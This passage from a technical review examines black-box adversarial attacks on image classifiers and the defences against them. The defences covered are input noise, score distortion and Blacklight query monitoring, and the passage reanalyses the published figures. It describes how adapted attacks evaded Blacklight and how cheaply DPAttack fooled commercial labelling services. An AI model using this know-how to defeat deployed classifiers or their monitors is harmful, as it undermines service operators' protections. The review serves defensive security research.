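| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

Attack success rates were higher against an adversarially trained network, at 32% to 36%. But the network had probably misclassified about 26% of the images before any attack, judging by Byun and colleagues' corrected figures for another attack. If those images weren't counted as successes, the rates would be about 6% to 10%, similar to the rates with noise.

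Byun and colleagues also tested a noise-aware version of HopSkipJump that submits each image several times and takes the majority label. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 1 and noise of 0.01, ordinary HopSkipJump succeeded on 22.7% of images with 10,000 queries, compared with 89.2% without the defence. Taking the majority of 20 answers raised the success rate to 46.6% but required 200,000 queries. Without voting, the same number of queries gave 31.0%. When few queries were allowed, voting lowered the success rate because it left the attack with fewer rounds. It hardly helped Sign-OPT or GeoDA.

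These results show that majority voting is an expensive remedy, but they don't show that noise is hard to evade. The noise-aware attack still used HopSkipJump's very short probes. For a flat boundary, let $\nu$ be the standard deviation of the defender's noise per pixel value and $\beta$ the typical distance that a probe moves towards or away from the boundary. The reasoning behind PopSkipJump's formula then gives the factor by which noise multiplies the number of probes:

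$$1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\beta^2} .$$

At a distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 original, $\beta$ is about 0.000006 for HopSkipJump. Noise of 0.01 therefore multiplies the required number of probes by about 2.9 million, and taking a majority of 20 barely reduces that. With PopSkipJump's longer probes, $\beta$ is 0.0033 and the factor is only about 10. The factor rises as the attack approaches the original, because the probes shrink with the distance, and is about 225 at a distance of 0.2.

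### Whose noise is larger?

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse the same kind of noise, mainly against score-based attacks. They also find that the result depends on the ratio between the defender's noise $\nu$ and the size $\mu$ of the attacker's own random changes. For a simple attack that estimates gradients from scores, they derive an upper limit on the expected number of queries that grows as

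$$\Big(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

This resembles the factor for label-only probes, although an upper limit on queries can't prove that an attack needs more of them. The limit guarantees the attacker that a certain number of queries is enough, and more noise only weakens that guarantee.

In experiments, a score-based attack called NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images when both kinds of noise had a size of 0.01. Qin and colleagues conclude that small noise isn't always an effective defence, and that earlier studies, including Byun and colleagues', overestimated it because they didn't consider attackers who make larger changes.

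The attacker can't increase those changes indefinitely, because a gradient estimated from distant points is less accurate. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender might therefore try to add more noise than the attacker can match. Qin and colleagues prepare the network for this by training it further on noisy images. After this training, a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.05 still classified 92.4% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 96.6% for the original network without noise.

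Averaging repeated answers helped one attack in their tests and slightly hurt another. With noise of 0.02 and a total budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per image reduced Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. For NES on ImageNet, the failure rate rose from 76.2% to 78.1% because the attack completed fewer steps.

As with diffusion purification, coarse changes should survive input noise better than fine ones. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image affects the classifier equally, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value has a combined effect with a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. At a distance of 8/255, reversing the signs of 18 values in RayS's direction has an effect of $18 \times 2 \times 0.031 \approx 1.1$, or two standard deviations of the noise. RayS could therefore judge most useful blocks correctly with one query until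 they became very small. Real blocks contain values with conflicting effects, so they would have to be larger to be judged as reliably. Neither Byun and colleagues nor Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested RayS. Its more recent successors, ADBA and DPAttack, also make comparisons that a false answer could reverse.

### Why robust accuracy misleads here

A noisy classifier makes some mistakes on unmodified images, and robust accuracy counts these together with the mistakes that an attack causes. Two noisy versions of the same network can therefore have different robust accuracies even at a perturbation limit of zero, where the attack can't change the image.

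The randomness also hides successful attacks. Suppose the classifier gives an altered image its true label in 49% of queries and one wrong label in the other 51%. The image has crossed the decision boundary, and a majority vote over enough queries would misclassify it. A single query still returns the right label almost half the time, so the noisy classifier gets a higher robust accuracy than the majority vote, although both have the same boundary.

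Border distance avoids this problem. After the attack, the evaluator draws a line through the original image and the attack's final image. The evaluator then uses the classifier's true probabilities, which the attacker never sees, to find the point on this line where the true class and the adversarial class are equally likely. The measure therefore compares the directions that attacks find, regardless of how noisy the classifier's answers are.

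Still, distance to the boundary doesn't measure how often an attacker will succeed. An image exactly on the boundary fools the service only about half the time, and some attackers need a reliable error. With Gaussian noise, the extra distance they need is usually small. If the boundary is flat and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, moving the image 0.08 past the boundary in ℓ2 distance raises the chance of an error from 50% to 95%.

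### Almost no extra robustness, at a high price

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump against several ways of randomising a network: dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons on each query; Gaussian noise added to the input; random cropping and resizing of the input; and drawing the label at random in proportion to the network's confidences. They used 500 MNIST images with a small convolutional network and 500 CIFAR-10 images with a DenseNet-121.

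For each kind of noise, PopSkipJump reached about the same border distance after a given number of rounds as HopSkipJump did on the noiseless network. The PopSkipJump paper concludes that the randomised defences offer almost no extra robustness to label-only attacks. This is good evidence about dropout, Gaussian noise and cropping, which could have moved the boundary. Drawing labels from the confidences could not have moved it, because the most likely label is still the one the original network would choose.

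The test also slightly favoured the attacker, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept only images that the network labelled correctly at least 75% of the time under one setting of random cropping. This excluded the images that the cropping disrupted most.

PopSkipJump maintained its distances by sending more queries, and at high noise levels an attack could take a million. At Clarifai's old price of $2.40 per thousand queries, that would cost $2,400 per image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of such attacks will depend greatly on the noise level.

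A service can also take a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, as region-based classification does. Some versions with much larger noise come with a proof of robustness. But as Qin and colleagues point out, the vote makes the answers more repeatable, which helps an attacker estimate gradients. Any protection must then come from the way the vote moves the decision boundary.

### A defence that adds noise only when the classifier is unsure

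*Closing the Gap* (2023) seems to contradict the PopSkipJump results. Zimmer and colleagues applied random noise and random cropping only to images that the classifier labelled with confidence below a threshold, as they did with JPEG compression. They report that this raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10, or 8 with no loss of accuracy on unmodified images, and by up to 20 points on CIFAR-100.

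The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 limit of 3. The last column gives the share of images that survived the attack, out of 100 that the undefended network had classified correctly.

| Gaussian noise | Applied to | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy under PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | All images | 94% | 53% |
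| 0.02 | Confidence below 0.97 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.05 | All images | 82% | 71% |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.07 | All images | 65% | 60% |
| 0.10 | All images | 36% | 33% |

The lower query limit explains part of the difference between the two papers. With noise of 0.05, the factor for PopSkipJump's probes is about 26 at a distance of 3. At that rate, 20,000 queries would allow about four rounds, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran 32 rounds and let the number of queries grow as needed. Noise can therefore protect many images at 20,000 queries without moving the boundary.

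Even without any defence, PopSkipJump failed on 47% of the images here, although the limit of 3 was generous. In Byun and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images against a different undefended CIFAR-10 network, with half as many queries and a limit of 1.

On ImageNet, with 40,000 queries and a limit of 21, PopSkipJump left even the undefended network with 97% accuracy, so this test provides almost no evidence about the defence. The probe length may explain the result. PopSkipJump's general formula makes probes $\sqrt{d}/100$ times as long as the current distance, or 3.9 times as long for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. If Zimmer and colleagues kept this setting, the probes would have been far too long to give useful information about the nearby boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had tested the attack only on small images.

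The choice of metric matters most when the noise is strong. With noise of 0.10 on all images, accuracy was 36% without an attack and 33% under attack, so nearly all the errors came from the defence. Noise of 0.07 raised robust accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 30 points. Applying the noise selectively is a sensible way to reduce this loss.

The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. With 100 images, the standard error is again about 5 points. The same undefended network kept 47% accuracy in the noise experiments and 41% in the cropping experiments, a difference of 6 points. The reported gains of 8 and 9 points are only slightly larger, and they are the best of 66 combinations of noise level and threshold.

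The evidence from CIFAR-100 is stronger. With random cropping to 27 by 27 pixels and a threshold of 0.6, robust accuracy rose from 17% without a defence to 37%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 60% to 58%. The 20-point gain is more than three standard errors, and several neighbouring settings gave similar results. However, this gain appears to be measured against no defence. Zimmer and colleagues report gains of about 8 points over applying noise or cropping to every image, at equal accuracy on unmodified images.

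PopSkipJump allows for noise, but it wasn't redesigned for a confidence threshold. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly to see whether the classifier's answers vary, and then look for confidently misclassified images outside the noisy region.

### Noise inside the network and adversarial training

Defenders can also randomise a network's features. Dropout does this, as do two defences that inject Gaussian noise. Random Self-Ensemble adds noise before each convolutional layer and averages several runs. Parametric Noise Injection adds noise to the weights or features, learns how much to add, and combines this with adversarial training.

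Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection looked about equally strong against ordinary HopSkipJump. In Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of images against Random Self-Ensemble and 20.6% against Parametric Noise Injection. When Zimmer and colleagues used PopSkipJump on versions of both defences, Random Self-Ensemble kept only 20% accuracy, less than their undefended network, while Parametric Noise Injection kept 98%.

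The 98% is questionable because the network classified only about 84% of unmodified images correctly. The figure may cover only images the network got right before the attack, or the attack may have malfunctioned. Either way, adversarial training could account for much of the difference between the two defences. An adversarially trained network without added noise kept 83% under the same attack, with about 91% accuracy on unmodified images. The best setting of noise or cropping without adversarial training kept 71%.

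Noise may still help protect an adversarially trained network. Qin and colleagues added noise to such networks and attacked them with Square Attack, using repeated queries and the settings that worked best for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, adding noise of 0.05 raised the attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. On ImageNet, the failure rate rose from 15.9% to 38.6%, and accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.2%. Square Attack uses scores, so these figures don't directly measure protection against label-only attacks. The attack was also allowed only 10,000 queries.

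Noise alone is a poor defence against an attacker who has a good substitute model and so needs fewer answers from the target. Byun and colleagues tested Subspace Attack, which combines the target's scores with gradients from substitutes. With 20,000 queries, it succeeded on every ImageNet image with no defence and on 61.2% with noise of 0.01. Against an adversarially trained network, adding the same noise cut its success rate from 55.6% to 16.4%, not counting images that the network had misclassified from the start.

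## Can a service protect itself by altering its answers or monitoring queries?

Altering the confidence scores and monitoring queries both leave the classifier's decision boundary unchanged. Altering the scores has no effect on a label-only attack as long as the top class stays the same. Monitoring stops label-only attacks not designed to evade it, but adapted attacks have evaded the best-known monitor.

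### Scores that point the wrong way

If a service distorts its scores but never changes the top class, each query returns the same label as it would without the defence. A label-only attack chooses its next query using only the labels it has already received, so given the same random numbers, it runs identically with and without the defence.

These defences are designed for attackers who read the scores. They usually try to reduce the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. The predicted class changes when the margin reaches zero, so a defence can mislead these attackers by returning scores that give a false margin.

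Chen (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence of this kind, known as AAA. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction of change within each one. A true margin $m$ appears as

$$D(m) = 2\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - m .$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2, so an attacker who lowers the true margin sees it rise. Chen reports that AAA kept a CIFAR-10 network at 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence.

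An attacker who knows about the reversal can try to raise the displayed margin instead. A second version of AAA uses a wavy curve to prevent this, but Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found in *Dashed Line Defense* that an attack that changes direction whenever it stalls can follow the curve. On one ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their own defence, published in February 2026, makes the displayed margin jump between two branches. If the true margin lies a distance $a$ above the start $b$ of its interval, the service displays either

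$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,a \quad \text{or} \quad b + h\tau - h\,a .$$

The choice depends on which of many narrow strips the true margin falls into. With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, some true margins appear as follows:

| True margin | Branch | Displayed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Upper | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | Lower | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 0.5 | Upper | 2.15 |

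An attacker who moves from a margin of 5.1 to 5.0 sees a large improvement and keeps the new image. Every image with a smaller positive margin then looks worse, so the attack gets stuck unless a single step crosses the decision boundary. An attacker who tries to raise the displayed margin gets stuck in a similar way on the upper branch.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence with four versions of Square Attack, three modified to escape such traps. They used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The version that worked best against the Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepts an image that seems worse for the attacker, but does so less often as the attack proceeds. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks.

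| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | AAA (wavy version), worst case | Dashed Line Defense, worst case | No defence, same attack as in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 41.5% | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The last column gives reason to doubt the worst-case figures. On the undefended WideResNet-50, the modified attack left 58.1% accuracy, whereas the ordinary attack left 1.6%. The strongest attack in the test was therefore weak even without a defence, and a better one might lower the 60.9% considerably.

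Fu and colleagues also prove that the ordinary attack rarely succeeds against a randomised version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. The theorem assumes that the original margin is at least $\tau$ and that no single step changes the scores much, and it covers only an attacker who accepts an image when the displayed margin falls.

They state that the defence "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks, because it leaves the decision boundary alone. This matters for the score-based results too, because a service that returns scores also reveals the top class. An attacker can ignore the scores and run RayS or DPAttack, which succeeded on the great majority of images against an undefended ResNet-50 with the same limit and fewer queries. The networks differ, but the defended WideResNet-50 seems very unlikely to keep its accuracy near 60.9% against an attacker who can choose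 which attack to use.

### Misdirecting the gradient

A defence from October 2026 computes its distortion from the network's own gradients. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, start from the gradient of the true margin $f$, which shows how each pixel affects it. For each query, the defence looks for altered confidences $\tilde{p}$ whose margin $\tilde{f}$ seems to respond to the pixels in a different way:

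$$\min_{\tilde{p}} \; \langle \nabla_x f, \nabla_x \tilde{f} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{p} - p\|_1 \le 0.5 .$$

The inner product is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The constraint limits the total change to the confidences so they remain somewhat useful to customers. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so the defence uses an approximation. If another class ends up with the highest confidence, the defence swaps the two classes' confidences to restore the original label.

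When Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05, the defence cut its success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 97.90% to 33.83% on an ImageNet transformer. The defence didn't reduce accuracy on unmodified images, but answering each query took about 15% longer.

The gradients were much less opposed than the formula suggests. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the attacker's apparent direction and the true one was about 25 to 28 degrees. On ten ImageNet images, many averages were near 50 degrees. A step that is 50 degrees off still makes 64% of the progress of a perfect one if the margin changes linearly. However, at that angle, an attack that tests random steps would misjudge about 28% of very small steps, and these mistakes accumulate.

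Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks meant to counter such defences, on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same transformer. One averages ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83% under the ℓ∞ limit. Averaging could hardly have helped, because this defence isn't random and gives the same answer each time a query is repeated. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how the defence would fare against an attack designed for it.

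Their main experiments use four attacks, all score-based, because they consider such attacks generally stronger and harder to defend against than label-only ones. The defence preserves the top class, so it has no effect on a label-only attack.

At best, distorting scores forces an attacker to rely on labels, which is no longer much of a burden for untargeted attacks. Javeri and colleagues tested the score-based Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.47% of images and averaged 134 queries per success. In a separate test with the same limits, Liu and colleagues found that the label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% and averaged 131 queries.

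### Fingerprinting every query

Query monitoring can affect a label-only attack because it looks at the images the attacker submits. The monitor that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 examines each account separately, so an attacker with many accounts can outlast it. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, instead compare each query with all recent queries, whoever sent them. Their system, Blacklight, makes a small fingerprint of each image in four steps:

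1. It adds a secret random number to each pixel value, wraps the result round at 255 and rounds it coarsely, in steps of 50. This leaves six possible levels. Blacklight uses the rounded copy only for the comparison, and the classifier receives the original image.
2. It writes out the pixel values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore yields 3,053 overlapping segments.
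3. It turns each segment into a number with a one-way hash function. Identical segments always give the same number, but nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the segment.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier query, Blacklight flags the new query and the service refuses to answer it.

Keeping the highest hashes amounts to taking a random but repeatable sample of segments. If Blacklight instead drew 50 segments independently from each of two identical CIFAR-10 images, the samples would share fewer than one segment on average. Because it always keeps the 50 highest hashes, identical images share all 50 and near-duplicates share most of them.

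Label-only attacks produce many such near-duplicates. HopSkipJump's probes on a CIFAR-10 image are such small steps that, on average, fewer than one of the 3,072 values would cross a rounding threshold. Most probes in a batch therefore have the same fingerprint. RayS makes larger changes, but reversing a block of 18 values late in its search changes fewer than 100 of the 3,053 segments.

### What Blacklight caught, and whom it would inconvenience

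Li and colleagues tested eight attacks, six of them label-only, on four image collections. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each. Blacklight detected every run, and no attack succeeded when the service refused all flagged queries. The table gives the label-only results on 500 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
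|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only NES | 20% | 2 | 98.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | 100% | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | 100% | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 8 | 99.1% |

The detection rate of 100% counts a run of thousands of queries as detected even if only one is flagged, so the share of queries flagged is more informative. That share was above 95% for every attack except the Boundary Attack, for which it was about 64% on the three collections of smaller images. Even there, refusing the flagged queries prevented every attack from succeeding.

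Any monitor that refuses similar images will also refuse some ordinary customers. When Li and colleagues submitted a million random ImageNet training images, Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of them. It also flagged 0.37% of Flickr photographs across 20 tests, each with 80,000 pictures of a single subject. The rate ranged from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. For frames from YouTube videos, it was 1.74%.

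The researchers removed exact duplicates before measuring these rates. About 1.3% of the Flickr pictures were duplicates, so counting them would raise the average false-positive rate to about 1.7%. A service with a deterministic classifier could safely answer exact duplicates, because an attacker learns nothing new from a repeated label, but it would have to recognise them separately.

Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's content moderation processes about 300 million images a day, so even a rate of 0.37% would affect 1.1 million images daily. The rate could also be higher at this scale, because each new image could resemble far more stored images. Blacklight keeps the harm small by refusing individual queries instead of closing accounts, and it regularly clears its records.

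Checking fingerprints requires little storage or time. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and checking a CIFAR-10 query against them takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it. Chen and colleagues' method took 12 seconds per query when applied to a million queries from all accounts together.

### When attackers know about the monitor

Designers of query monitors have usually tested them against informed attackers and found them secure. Chen and colleagues report that their scheme withstood an attack they designed for monitored services. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against several adapted attacks. In one experiment, up to 25% of the attacks succeeded when Blacklight ran without its secret random numbers, but with them, none succeeded within 100,000 queries, even when the attacker knew the window length and rounding step.

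Later tests by other researchers gave different results. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examined four monitors, including Blacklight and the 2019 scheme, and concluded that such defenses are not yet secure.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack and competing attacks against Blacklight with its standard ImageNet settings. They attacked a vision transformer with at most 100 queries per image and counted an attack as failed as soon as Blacklight flagged it.

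| Attack | Flagged | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, TtBA, RayS, ADBA | 100% | 0% |
| Bounce, better of two versions | 95% | 5% |
| DPAttack, not adapted | 76.5% to 78% | 22% to 24.5% |
| DPAttack, adapted to Blacklight | 0% | 41% to 43% |

The results for the older attacks support Blacklight's original claims. Blacklight flagged HopSkipJump after an average of 9 queries, close to the 7 that Li and colleagues found, and it caught RayS after 5 and ADBA after 2. But the adapted attack never triggered an alarm, and it was more successful than the unadapted one. If the test used 200 images, as Liu and colleagues' experiments generally did, zero detections would be unlikely unless the true detection rate was below about 1.5%.

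DPAttack also undermines an assumption behind Blacklight. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, wrote in 2022 that even the most efficient attacks needed thousands of queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack needs a median of 36 queries per successful attack, which leaves a monitor far fewer queries to examine. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks and DPAttack is untargeted.

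Several newer monitors look for more than pairs of similar images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing each query with one earlier query at a time causes false alarms and makes evasion easier. Another detector, *Mind the Gap* (2025), analyses how an attacker updates successive queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) combines image similarity with patterns over time in the classifier's confidences. A service that returns only labels can still use this method, because it can read the confidences internally. The paper reports high accuracy, including against an adaptive attack that had evaded earlier monitors. The claims for all three detectors come from their designers, and a literature search found no independent adaptive test of any of them. Because earlier monitors were evaded, there is good reason to wait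 for such a test.

### Attacks on commercial services

Real services may combine several of these defences or use none of them. Liu and colleagues tested four commercial image-labelling services using photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. Because queries cost money, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA. The table shows success rates for DPAttack's automatic version and for ADBA.

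| Service | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.10 | ADBA, limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Google | 100% | 53% | 100% | 68% |
| Tencent | 75% | 33% | 97% | 56% |
| Baidu | 90% | 65% | 99% | 80% |

DPAttack needed about 20 queries per success, which would cost about five cents at Clarifai's old price, so charging for queries is hardly a deterrent.

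The success rates are harder to interpret than those for ordinary classifiers, partly because many tags are nearly synonymous. A labelling service also uses its own tags instead of ImageNet's fixed list of classes. Liu and colleagues' general definition of success is a top label that differs from the image's true label. If the true label is "German shepherd", a service that answers "dog" is already wrong before the attack.

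The results are also weak evidence about any particular defence, because the services don't disclose what they use. Tencent's lower rate at a limit of 0.05 could come from a more robust network, from preprocessing or from a different set of tags. The 100% rates for Imagga and Google don't show that a query monitor failed, because those services may not have had one. ADBA's results may not be comparable across services either. Its successful attacks at a limit of 0.05 averaged 105 queries on Imagga but only 26 to 28 on the others, so the query budgets may have differed. To measure what a defence contributes, a researcher would need to attack the same service with the defence switched on and off, which only the company can arrange.
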